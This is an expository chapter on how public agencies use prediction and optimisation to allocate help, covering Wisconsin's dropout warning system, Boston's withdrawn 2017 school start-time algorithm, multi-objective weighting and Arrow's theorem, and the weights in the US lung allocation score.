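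Some analysts assume treatment effects instead of estimating them. To decide who should receive transfers, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) assumes that each household could consume the whole transfer while its other consumption stayed the same. A dollar then raises any household's consumption by a dollar, so the agency only needs to predict who is poor. The assumption is probably cautious, since reviews find that transfers tend to increase work and earnings. It suits cash better than tutoring or home visits, because an hour of those services may help some people a great deal and others not at all.

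An agency that does estimate effects can also misjudge them. Haushofer and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary regression, a standard tool for targeting aid. The regression predicted an average gain in consumption of 816 for the households it selected, but their actual gain was 354. The random forest predicted a gain of 325 for the households it selected, which was below their actual gain of 443.

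### Field studies in schools, universities and job centres

Most public agencies have much weaker evidence than the Kenyan experiment provides. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, predicted each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked pupils' risk well. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

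Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These pupils were nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would be the label's effect. Labelling a pupil high rather than moderate risk appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6, so the system may have helped considerably or not at all. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off, not to those at greatest risk. It also measures the effect of the label rather than of a specific programme, since one school might have responded with tutoring and another with a phone call.

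Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They built one model from all the data and another from only school and district data, and compared the 11% of pupils each ranked as most likely to drop out. Of the pupils chosen using individual data, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those chosen by school and district. If help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping 1,000 pupils produces 50 extra graduates under either model, so the state could skip the individual scores and direct money to struggling schools. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

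This argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that effects differed among the subgroups they checked, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out differences. Targeting by school also leaves out struggling pupils in good schools. Even if the total number of graduates stayed the same, the state would have to decide whether that is acceptable. In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores while it explored tools that would better meet schools' current needs.

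The Georgia State advising trial has a stronger design, but it tested something else. According to Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*, researchers randomly assigned 10,946 students at 11 universities to either the programme or their university's usual advising. All the students came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college. Those in the programme got a dedicated adviser who drew up a degree plan and received alerts when they went off track.

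A secondary analysis of Georgia State alone found the seven-point rise in graduation. Across all 11 universities, Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS* reports no significant effect on graduation or on whether students stayed enrolled. Georgia State had developed the programme and was the only university to run it for six years. That may explain its success, but so may other differences between the universities, or luck.

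Even at Georgia State, the trial cannot show that the algorithm picked the right students, because those in the programme received the advisers, the plans and the alerts together. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes that advisers used meetings as well as warnings to identify students who needed support. They might have done just as well by calling students in alphabetical order instead of following the alerts. Testing this would have required a third group of students who had the advisers without the alerts.

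A Swiss trial came closest to testing recommendations based on treatment effects. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) evaluated software that predicted how each jobseeker would fare in each available programme and suggested the best one. A random half of the caseworkers in several employment offices used it, and the other half served as a comparison. The sample included 35,390 jobseekers, according to the research network J-PAL. Caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the suggestions.

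IZA, a labour economics institute, concludes that caseworkers need stronger incentives to comply. That follows only if the software's advice would have helped jobseekers, and the trial could not show whether it would have, because so few caseworkers followed it. The caseworkers may have been protecting their autonomy, or they may have had information about their clients that the software lacked. The trial does show that accurate estimates of treatment effects do not help jobseekers unless caseworkers act on them.

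None of these studies compared a rule based on risk with a rule based on treatment effects. An agency could compare them by randomly assigning offices to each rule and measuring outcomes for everyone eligible, including people who received no help.

### Deciding without a credible estimate

An agency often has to allocate help before it has any such comparison. It can then draw lots among people it has no good reason to rank. Wisconsin's system attached an error margin of about three percentage points to most scores, so there was little basis for putting a pupil with a 77% predicted chance of graduating ahead of one with 78%. A lottery among pupils within that margin is at least as fair as ranking them, and those not selected form a comparison group.

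*Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) discusses algorithms that build such random choices into repeated decisions, mostly using what they have learned so far but deciding some cases at random to learn more. It warns against copying these methods from online advertising. An advertiser sees within moments whether someone clicks, whereas a public agency may pursue several goals and wait years for results; the main result at Georgia State took six. A lottery among near-equals also provides no evidence about the people at the top of the list, who always receive help.

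Old records can provide bounds, a range that must contain the treatment effect if certain assumptions hold. Suppose the council has records of 100 hospital leavers. Caseworkers helped 40 of them, 10 of whom became homeless, and did not help the other 60, 30 of whom became homeless. If the council assumes nothing about how the caseworkers chose whom to help, helping all 100 rather than none could prevent as many as 60 cases of homelessness or cause as many as 40. It would prevent 60 if the 30 people who kept their homes with help would have lost them without it, and the 30 who became homeless without help would have kept their homes with it.

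The council could narrow the range by assuming that help never makes anyone homeless and that the people caseworkers chose to help were at least as much at risk as the rest. Half of the people without help became homeless, so at least 20 of the 40 people who were helped would have become homeless without it. Only 10 did, so help prevented at least 10 cases, and the range becomes 10 to 60. Hospital leavers should then rank above people staying with relatives, or at worst level with them, because there are only 10 cases to prevent among people staying with relatives. The range is still too wide to rank hospital leavers against people behind on rent. If somebody doubts an assumption, the council can drop it and see whether the decision changes.

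When people disagree about what works, the council can test each plan under each of their theories. The table shows how many cases each plan for the 200 places would prevent, according to the council's figures and according to the caseworker's.

| Who gets the 200 places | Council's figures | Caseworker's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated evictions and hospital leavers | 31 | 56 |
| Hospital leavers and people behind on rent | 55 | 30 |
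| All hospital leavers, plus half of each of the other two groups by lottery | 43 | 43 |

The best plan includes hospital leavers on both sets of figures, so the council can give them 100 places without resolving the dispute. If it gives the other 100 to a single group, the whole plan may prevent only 30 or 31 cases. Dividing them by lottery brings the total to 43 whoever is right, at most 13 fewer than the best plan. The lottery should also give the council a good idea, after a year, of whose figures are closer. Among the people with repeated evictions, about 40 of the 50 without a place are expected to become homeless. About 37 of the 50 with a place will too if the council's figures are right, but only 22 if the caseworker's are.

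This method protects the council only against the theories on its list. Suppose the town has a fixed number of cheap rooms, and each person the programme houses takes one that someone else would have found. The programme would then prevent hardly any homelessness, whichever group it served. The lottery results would still make the help look effective, because the losers would do worse as the winners took the rooms. In Kenya, where the transfers also benefited neighbours who received nothing, Haushofer and colleagues had to check whether such indirect effects could explain their results. They found no strong evidence that they did, though their tests were indirect.

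All of these methods work less well for one-off and irreversible decisions. Suppose the council is considering selling its only hostel to pay for the programme. It cannot draw lots with one building. Records from other towns might give bounds, but only if the council assumes those towns resemble its own, and a policy that nobody has tried has no records.

The council can still compare rival theories, but it has to count how long a mistake would last. Suppose selling the hostel would prevent 10 cases of homelessness a year under one theory and cause 10 a year under the other. If the council wrongly keeps the hostel and discovers the mistake after two years, it has failed to prevent 20 cases. If it wrongly sells and cannot replace the building for 20 years, it causes 200. It could instead lease the building out for two years, or move a random half of the residents into flats before deciding.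 Either would cost money, and the trial might not show what happens when the hostel closes and nobody can go back to it.

Waiting for evidence can also have irreversible effects. If people are likely to die outdoors this winter, a two-year trial that leaves some of them without help may do more lasting harm than choosing the wrong programme now.

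## Combining several goals into one objective

A council may have sound figures for every goal and still not know which plan is best, because different plans do better on different goals. Suppose it can afford one of three programmes and has scored each out of 10 for how much it would help people sleeping rough and how much it would help homeless families.

| Programme | Rough sleepers | Families |
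|---|---|---|
| A: hostels and outreach | 10 | 0 |
| B: family flats | 0 | 10 |
| C: some of each | 4 | 4 |

An algorithm needs a rule that turns the two scores into one ranking. Let f₁(x) be programme x's score for rough sleepers and f₂(x) its score for families. Three rules are common, and all of them extend to more than two goals:

- **Weighted sum:** maximise w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x), where the weights w₁ and w₂ say how much each goal counts.
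- **Strict priority order:** maximise f₁(x), and use f₂(x) only to choose among programmes that tie.
- **One goal under limits:** maximise f₁(x) among the programmes with f₂(x) ≥ L, where L is the lowest acceptable score for families.

If rough sleepers count twice as much as families, the weighted sums are 20 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C, so A wins. A also wins if rough sleepers have strict priority. If families must score at least 3, A is ruled out and C wins, because it does more for rough sleepers than B.

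Under a strict order, any gain on the first goal, however small, outweighs any loss on the second. If a fourth programme scored 9.9 for rough sleepers and 10 for families, the council would still have to choose A, giving up all the benefit to families to gain a tenth of a point for rough sleepers. Few people hold such a view, except perhaps about safety, so analysts often treat small differences on the first goal as ties.

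A limit has the same fault as the 180-night threshold for shelter use, because it accepts a score of 3 and rejects 2.9. Several limits together may also rule out every option. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a study of how to draw school zones in San Francisco, reports that imposing every ideal constraint often makes the problem impossible to solve. People then have to decide which constraints to relax.

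### The compromise that no weights select

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates make up the Pareto frontier, as in the search for reservoir policies. A programme scoring 3 for rough sleepers and 4 for families would be off the frontier because C dominates it. The council could drop that programme without discussing weights. A, B and C are all on the frontier, since moving from any one of them to another makes one group worse off.

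C is on the frontier, but it never has the highest weighted sum. Let rough sleepers have weight w and families 1 − w. Then A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Since w or 1 − w is at least a half, A or B always scores at least 5, which is more than C.

On a graph with one goal on each axis, the straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies below it. A weighted sum can select only plans on the outer edge of the graph, so it cannot select C. If C scored 6 on both goals, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

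The algorithm can find C if a minimum is set for one of the goals. When it maximises the score for rough sleepers, it selects A if there is no minimum score for families, C with any minimum up to 4, and B with a higher one. Raising the minimum step by step therefore finds the whole frontier, which is one way to draw a trade-off curve.

If the council could run A one year and B the next, each group would average 5, which is better than C for both, so it would be right to reject C. But missing C matters if the council has to choose once or if families cannot wait a year, because the average does not help those families.

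### What a weight means

Saying that two goals have "equal weight" means nothing without saying how each goal was measured. Suppose a school district is comparing two timetables.

| Timetable | Yearly saving | Pupils who start too early |
|---|---|---|
| P | £2 million | 300 |
| Q | £1 million | 100 |

The district subtracts early starters from savings and gives both a weight of 1. If it measures savings in millions of pounds and early starters in hundreds, P scores 2 − 3 = −1 and Q scores 1 − 1 = 0, so Q wins. If it keeps the same timetables and weights but measures savings in units of £100,000, P scores 20 − 3 = 17 and Q scores 10 − 1 = 9, so P wins.

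A common remedy is to rescale each goal so that the best available plan gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With weights of 0.6 for savings and 0.4 for pupils, P then scores 0.6 and Q scores 0.4. Suppose someone adds timetable R, which saves nothing and has 100 early starters. Nobody would choose R, because Q dominates it. But R becomes the new worst plan for savings, which raises Q's rescaled saving from 0 to 0.5 and its total to 0.7, so Q now ranks above P.

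Keeping the original units and stating the weight as an exchange rate is safer. P saves £1 million a year more than Q but has 200 more pupils starting early, so choosing Q means giving up £5,000 a year for each pupil spared an early start. People can debate whether that is too much, whoever sets the figure.

In *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, Bertsimas and Delarue used a weight of this kind to assign students with special needs to summer schools in Boston. Their formula adds students' travel to γ times the number of classrooms, so γ is the extra travel worth accepting to avoid staffing one more classroom.

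### Keeping more than one good plan

An agency can also avoid committing itself to a single optimum. In 1979 the environmental engineer Downey Brill argued that public plans always have goals that nobody has put into the model. The plan people would like best may therefore score slightly below the optimum on the modelled goals, or even lie off the frontier. In 1982 he and two colleagues, Shoou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins, published a method for finding such plans:

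1. Find the plan with the best score.
2. Decide how much of that score people would give up for a plan that is better in other ways, say 10%.
3. Among the plans that score at least 90% of the best, find the one that has least in common with the plans already found.
4. Repeat until the new plans are no longer very different, then let people compare them on everything they care about.

Among the ten applicants for three flats, housing A, E and I covers the most predicted nights in shelter, at 770. Only two of the other 119 possible choices come within 10% of that total, and both include F. A, E and F cover 740 nights, and A, I and F cover 720. The last group has 0.12 expected deaths between them, compared with 0.07 for A, E and I. A council that worried about deaths but had left them out of the formula might give up 50 nights to house the group with more expected deaths. A gets a flat in all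 three plans, so the council only has to argue about which two of E, F and I get the others.

Brill's method is useful when a goal is missing from the formula. A portfolio is useful when people accept the scores but disagree about fairness. A welfare function is a formula that turns the benefits to different groups into one number, and one well-known family of them is

W(u₁, u₂) = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

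where u₁ and u₂ are the benefits to the two groups and p is at most 1. When p is 1, W is the ordinary average. As p falls, the worse-off group counts for more, until W depends almost entirely on that group.

For the three housing programmes, A and B tie for first when p is 1, with 5 points each to C's 4. When p is 0.5, A and B score 2.5 and C still scores 4. C overtakes them when p falls below about 0.76, so this family of formulas can select the compromise that weighted sums miss.

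A portfolio is a small set of plans that contains, for every welfare function in the family, at least one plan close to the best. For every value of p, programme C alone is within 20% of the best, and A and C together include a best programme. Algorithms can build portfolios for problems with far too many plans to list.

The guarantee covers only disagreements between objectives in the family. Every objective in this family treats the two groups alike, so A and B always tie. A portfolio of A and C would be of little use to a councillor who cares mainly about families.

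### Boston's timetable

In 2017 Boston tried to set the start times of all 125 of its public schools with one objective function. School districts stagger start times so that each bus can serve several schools in a morning. A Boston policy from 1990 put schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 am, and required the groups to swap times every five years. The swaps would have shared out the bad times, but the district never enforced them.

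Most schools therefore kept their 1990 times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) reported in *From School Buses to Start Times* that 74% of high school students started before 8 am, although medical research links such early starts to depression, car accidents and lower grades in teenagers. Students from poor families were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

Dimitris Bertsimas and his two doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won a contest to plan the district's bus routes. Their program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for routes drawn by hand. The district cautiously took 50 buses off the road, which saved about $5 million a year without lengthening the average ride. It could also estimate the bus costs of a new timetable in 30 minutes. Designing routes by hand had taken about 3,000 hours, according to Daniel, a local reporter.

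Boston Public Schools had already surveyed families and staff about start times. Its *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) reports that 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff rated every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but people disagreed even within schools. At one large elementary school, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it.

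To combine the answers, the analysts rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. They gave parents' ratings twice the weight of staff ratings. Rescaling stopped people who gave high marks to everything from distorting the average, but it also removed information about how strongly people felt. Suppose one parent rates 7:15 as a 6 and every other time as a 7, while another rates 7:15 as a 1 because she would lose her job. After rescaling, 7:15 scores 0 for both parents.

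Response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. To stop a handful of replies from deciding a school's score, the analysts added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average views of the whole city. If only three real parents had answered, the citywide average made up half of the parents' score for that school. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledged that the survey could not show whether poorer families, with different working hours, wanted different times for their younger children.

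The team then drew a trade-off curve, with the average preference score on one axis and the number of buses on the other. Each extra point on the score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district had never been able to quantify any of these trade-offs before. It concluded that maximising the average preference made little sense, because every start time had supporters and critics at every school.

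### From four goals to a vote

People agreed more readily on broad aims. The district's consultations produced four goals, which it wanted to achieve fairly across the city:

1. As many high school students as possible should start after 8 am.
2. As few elementary students as possible should finish after 4 pm.
3. Schools with many special-needs students should get priority.
4. Savings on buses should go into classrooms.

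The objective was a weighted sum of penalties, which the algorithm made as low as it could:

total penalty = η₁C₁ + η₂C₂ + … + ηₖCₖ

Each penalty C measures how badly a timetable does on one aim, and each η is a weight from the district. Some penalties depend on a single school, such as a high school that starts at 7:30. Others depend on a pair of schools, such as two whose times prevent one bus from serving both. A penalty for unfairness can use the squared difference between the average results of two groups of schools.

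Officials spoke of 1.8 octodecillion possible timetables, the number that 120 schools with three possible start times each would give (3¹²⁰). No computer can check them all. Instead, the program picked a few schools at random, found the best times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeated this until it found no more improvements. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose a scenario labelled "Optimal". The search method works well in tests but does not prove that its result is the best possible.

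The proposed schedule was a great improvement by the district's own measures. The share of high school students starting before 8 am would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 pm would fall from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that up to $18 million could go into classrooms.

Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman breaks down school start times by race in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Under the existing timetable, 39% of white students started between 8 and 9 am, and they were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the new timetable, about 54% of students in every major racial group would start then.

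On 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the policy, which set out the goals that timetables should optimise. Families saw their own schools' times only the next day. Bertsimas and colleagues call the policy the city's first reform of school start times in thirty years, although Gewertz (2007), in *Teaching A National Roundup*, reported an earlier unanimous vote to let ten high schools try later starts.

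### The protests and the withdrawal

The new timetable changed the hours of 105 of the 125 schools, according to NBC Boston. Some people were delighted. Charlestown High School would start at 8:30 instead of 7:30, and many of its students had been catching buses at about 5:30 am to cross the city.

The Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* reported that 17 schools, most of them elementary or K–8 schools, would open at least two hours earlier. The Mendell Elementary School would finish at 1:55 pm instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, a lawyer with a five-year-old there, expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, would start at 7:15 am instead of 8:30. The family of one pupil there, a three-year-old with a feeding tube, needed almost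 two hours to leave the house.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition. At a packed committee meeting, protesters carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". CBS News' *Boston Parents Voice Concerns Over New School Start Times* reports that John Hanlon, the district's head of operations, defended the timetable by saying that if some schools had to start at 7:15 and others at 9:30, research favoured the earlier time for younger children.

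Most of the protesters seem to have been white, in a school system where only about 15% of families are. Ito, then at MIT, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes changing his mind a few weeks later, when the researchers showed him a photograph of the protest and explained who would have gained. He now thinks that families who liked their new times probably paid less attention, so the size of the protest is a poor guide to what most families wanted.

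But opposition extended beyond white and wealthy people. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, arguing that low-income households have less flexibility and would struggle to adjust. The survey had left that question open.

On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter quoted in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), Chang maintained that it would have achieved its academic goal but had disrupted families more than the district intended. He also said the existing times still contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*.

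### What the objective left out

Several of the complaints concerned something the formula left out. It included the district's bus costs, but families' childcare costs were not among its four goals. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) reports that officials had moved elementary schools to earlier start times to hold down transport spending, and that parents objected to having a cost shifted onto them. If 6,000 families had each paid $3,000 more for after-school care, their extra spending would have equalled the whole $18 million.

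The second goal also penalised only dismissals after 4 pm, so a school that finished at 1:55 did as well on it as one that finished at 3:30. Parents had complained about late dismissals, but few can have meant that any earlier time would be acceptable. Hitch's navy had the same problem when its formula kept ships in harbour. A limit on early dismissals would have dealt with the worst cases, and Ito notes that the team could have added one.

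A weighted sum also lets gains in one place make up for losses in another. The team gave special-needs schools priority by maximising a preference score weighted by each school's number of special-needs students, but that score can rise even if one school loses badly. Staff and parents at Henderson overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, and the district had promised exceptions for schools like it. A promise to a particular school is better written as a constraint.

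The new timetable was better than the old one on almost every measure the district published, so keeping the old one looked irrational. But adding just one goal, "change as little as possible", puts the old timetable on the Pareto frontier, however unfair it is, because no new timetable can match its perfect score on that goal.

### Would another term have saved the plan?

Bertsimas and colleagues replied that the families' "legitimate concerns" could be modelled as further objectives in the same formula, and they were largely right about the mathematics.

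| Objection | How to add it | What would still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The change is too big | A penalty that grows with the number of minutes moved | It protects families who already have good times |
| Young children finish too early | A limit or penalty on early dismissals | How much bus money a family's childcare is worth |
| Siblings have different hours | A penalty for pairs of schools that share many families | Whose school should move |
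| Henderson needs a later start | A constraint on Henderson's time | Which other schools deserve one |
| Nobody asked us | None | Whether the decision was legitimate |

The last objection came from an opinion piece in the Bay State Banner. The piece accepted that most parents at the district's meetings had supported later high school starts, but said that nobody had asked them about earlier starts for elementary schools. Adding a penalty to the formula cannot resolve this objection, because the objection would apply even to a timetable that the parents liked.

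A different explanation, which Rittel and Webber would have expected, is that people discover some goals only when they see a plan. The Boston evidence supports a narrower version. The team had already explored limiting change as one of its objectives, but the district learned from the protests how much that goal mattered to people once they knew the size of the change and which schools it would affect. Many of the angry parents still supported later starts for high schools.

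This is a problem for anyone who asks for weights in advance. Parents who say that teenagers' sleep matters more than stability may be imagining a change of 20 minutes, and a weight based on their answer may be far too low for a change of two hours. School zoning has a similar problem, according to a seminar abstract for *Optimization Meets Participation*, because agencies usually ask people for their preferences before showing them any feasible maps, which limits how much influence those people can have.

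Goodman blames the political process. The district held 17 meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but it never clearly showed them how their own children's days might change, or let them try out the model. Once the times were public, the district used its website to suggest after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but not rerunning the program for a single school. Goodman thinks that people who had worked with early versions might have asked for more stability, and that the team could easily have produced a more stable timetable.

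This explains why the objections came so late, and the order of events supports the explanation, because the committee voted before anyone could see what the goals meant for each school. But it does not show that a better process would have rescued the reform. Goodman accepts that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however the district explained it, and that more stability would have meant less equity. The district could have learned from better consultation how much of one it had to give up for the other, but people who valued them differently would still have disagreed about the choice.

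According to K-12 Dive, Bertsimas later said of the protests that when a change harms people's own children, "it is hard to see the big picture". That may be true of some parents, but a father who works out that he will have to pay for three more hours of childcare has identified a cost that the overall assessment left out.

For their next city, San Francisco, the researchers changed their approach. Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian worked with the school district on the method described in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. An earlier abstract by Lian describes a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" in which officials understand the goals but cannot solve the optimisation problem, while researchers can solve it but do not understand the policy. The new method is interactive, so officials can look at timetables, revise what they want and run the program again. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough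 Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that San Francisco changed the times of all 133 of its schools in 2021. Delarue says in *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets* that bus costs also fell.

San Francisco's success is encouraging, but it is one city, and other things also differed. California had passed a law requiring most high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 a.m. from 2022. That made the most important goal a constraint, so the district no longer had to persuade anyone to accept it.

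### Boston since 2017

Bertsimas and colleagues described the timetable as delayed while the district adjusted the weights and constraints. Jamaica Plain News reported that the district kept its existing times for 2018–19 and promised to involve more people in developing the next plan. Goodman, however, wrote that Boston quickly abandoned the project and that Chang eventually resigned.

The district did keep the bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district used the routing algorithm two years running and cut its fleet by 7% in the first summer. In 2021 the district used a simplified version of Bertsimas and Delarue's model to compare the costs of several ways of assigning students to summer schools, and then to make the assignments. Bertsimas and Delarue had become more modest about such tools, and wrote that a district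 with school choice was unlikely to adopt a purely optimised plan in full but could use one as a baseline for judging its current policies.

By March 2026 Boston parents were complaining about late buses. *Boston Public School parents rail about late school buses at hearing* (Wintersmith, 2026) reports that the district's head of transportation was trying to hire and train more drivers. The routing program's main objective was to use as few buses as possible. It allowed for traffic by having buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, and the length of that margin is also a choice between saving money and getting children to school on time. Late buses have many causes, however, and the complaints do not show that the routing program is one of them.

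## Deciding whose priorities set the weights

A weighted sum needs weights, and few people can say offhand that danger should count for 57% of a housing decision. Analysts therefore ask easier questions, such as how people would divide 100 points among the goals, or how much of one goal they would give up for some of another. The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, has people compare two goals at a time and calculates weights from their answers. The American transplant network used it in 2020 to ask patients and professionals how to rank people waiting for lungs. Five years later, the network's board changed the resulting weights against the advice of its lung committee.

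### Turning comparisons into weights

Suppose the council with three flats asks a nurse to compare three goals: housing people in danger of dying, housing people who face the most nights in shelters, and saving public money. For each pair, she decides which goal matters more and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). She says that danger of dying matters twice as much as nights in shelters and four times as much as saving money, and that nights in shelters matter twice as much as saving money.

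| | Danger | Duration | Savings | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 57% |
| Duration | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 29% |
| Savings | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 14% |

Each number in the first three columns is how many times as important the goal on the left is as the goal at the top. To get a goal's weight, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in its row, takes the cube root and divides it by the sum of the three cube roots, 3.5. With more than three goals, Saaty's method needs matrix algebra to find the table's principal eigenvector, but for three goals this shortcut gives the same weights.

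The nurse's answers fit together, since 2 × 2 = 4. A doctor might answer that danger matters four times as much as duration, and duration four times as much as savings, but that danger matters only twice as much as savings. The first two answers imply 16, not 2. Yet the products of the doctor's rows are also 8, 1 and 1/8, so the doctor gets exactly the same weights as the nurse. The analyst needs a separate check to find the conflict:

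1. Write the weights as 4, 2 and 1. For danger, multiply each of the doctor's answers by the weight of the goal at the top of its column, add the results and divide by danger's own weight: (1 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ 4 = 3.5. The other two goals also give 3.5. Perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of goals.
2. Subtract 3 and divide by 2, which is one less than the number of goals. The result is 0.25.
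3. Divide by 0.58, Saaty's average for people who answer at random about three goals. The result is 0.43.

By convention, a score above 0.1 means the person should reconsider their answers. The check detects inconsistent answers, but it cannot show that anyone's priorities are right. A treasurer who reverses all the nurse's answers passes it perfectly, with weights of 14% for danger, 29% for duration and 57% for savings.

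### An average that nobody chose

The table applies the nurse's and the treasurer's weights to the ten applicants described earlier. It divides each applicant's figures by the highest in the group, so that the best score on any goal is 1, and multiplies the weighted total by 100. Bold type marks the three people who would get flats. The table leaves out four applicants who would not get one under either set of weights.

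| Applicant | Nurse | Treasurer | Average of their weights | Average of their answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, kidney failure | **77.7** | **81.3** | **79.5** | **76.8** |
| I, shelters and psychiatric wards | **48.9** | **63.5** | **56.2** | **57.2** |
| B, heart failure, sleeps rough | **59.0** | 18.8 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| C, often in jail | 25.7 | **50.6** | 38.2 | 36.9 |
| F, older, with diabetes | 48.8 | 35.5 | **42.1** | 43.4 |
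| A, years in a shelter | 40.2 | 39.4 | 39.8 | **43.8** |

The nurse would give the third flat to B, and the treasurer would give it to C. If the council averages their weights, the flat goes to F. Groups that use Saaty's method often average the members' answers to the comparison questions instead, by multiplying them and taking a root. The nurse's 4 for danger over savings and the treasurer's 1/4 then combine to 1. All three goals get equal weight, and the flat goes to A.

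F and A are both reasonable choices. The nurse would rather house either of them than C, and the treasurer would rather house either of them than B. But nobody on the council holds the weights used to select them, and the analyst decided which of the two got a home by choosing an averaging method.

### Arrow's theorem and the cost of avoiding it

The council could skip the weights and vote on the applicants. Suppose the nurse now ranks people purely by their chance of death, the shelter manager by nights in shelter and the treasurer by public cost. For three of the applicants, their rankings are:

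- Nurse: F, A, E
- Manager: A, E, F
- Treasurer: E, F, A

Applicant F beats A, A beats E, and E beats F, each by two votes to one, so the majority has no first choice. If the council votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining applicant, whoever picks the first pair decides who gets the flat.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this problem goes far beyond majority voting. Suppose two or more people each rank three or more options, and a rule turns their rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow wanted the rule to meet four conditions:

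- It works whatever rankings people hold, and always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everybody ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.

No rule meets all four, so a council that wants a ranking has to give something up.

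It could give up the condition about pairs and award points for each place. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, F, A and E tie on 3 each. If G, who sleeps in a car, joins the list and the points run from 3 to 0, F and E get 5 but A gets 4. A falls behind even though nobody has changed the order in which they rank A, E and F.

A vote could settle the weights if people's preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose 100 residents are choosing one number, the weight of danger against savings, and everyone prefers weights closer to their own ideal. The median ideal then beats any other weight in a majority vote, so there is no risk of a cycle. If 51 residents want 90% and 49 want 10%, the result is 90% and the minority has no effect on it. Averaging would give about 51%, which nobody wanted. With three or more goals, there is usually no set of weights that beats every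 other.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order in which people rank things. Another way to avoid its impossibility result is to use Saaty's method, in which people also rate how strongly they prefer one thing to another, from 1 to 9. The council then has to assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's, and anyone who expects to be outnumbered has a reason to answer 9. Giving the decision to one official also avoids cycles, but it makes that official a dictator in Arrow's sense.

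To produce an answer, each of these methods requires somebody to decide whom to ask, how to word the comparisons, whether strong feelings count for more and how to treat groups of different sizes. These choices also settle disputes about values, but people affected by the decision are less likely to notice them than a published weight.

### How the lung score got its weights

Until March 2023, American hospitals offered donated lungs first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* that a patient 248 miles away came before a sicker one at 252. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules under federal oversight, replaced this distance cutoff with a composite allocation score. Each patient gets a rating on every component of the score,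 and a computer multiplies each rating by that component's weight and adds the results. The patient with the highest total gets the first offer.

The table compares the weights the old rules implied, the answers the network's lung committee and the public gave in 2020, and the weights the network adopted. The first three columns come from Alcorn's *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (2020), and the other two come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

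| Component | Old rules | Committee | Public exercise | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes donors hard to find (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% | 10% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
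| Having donated an organ | none | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
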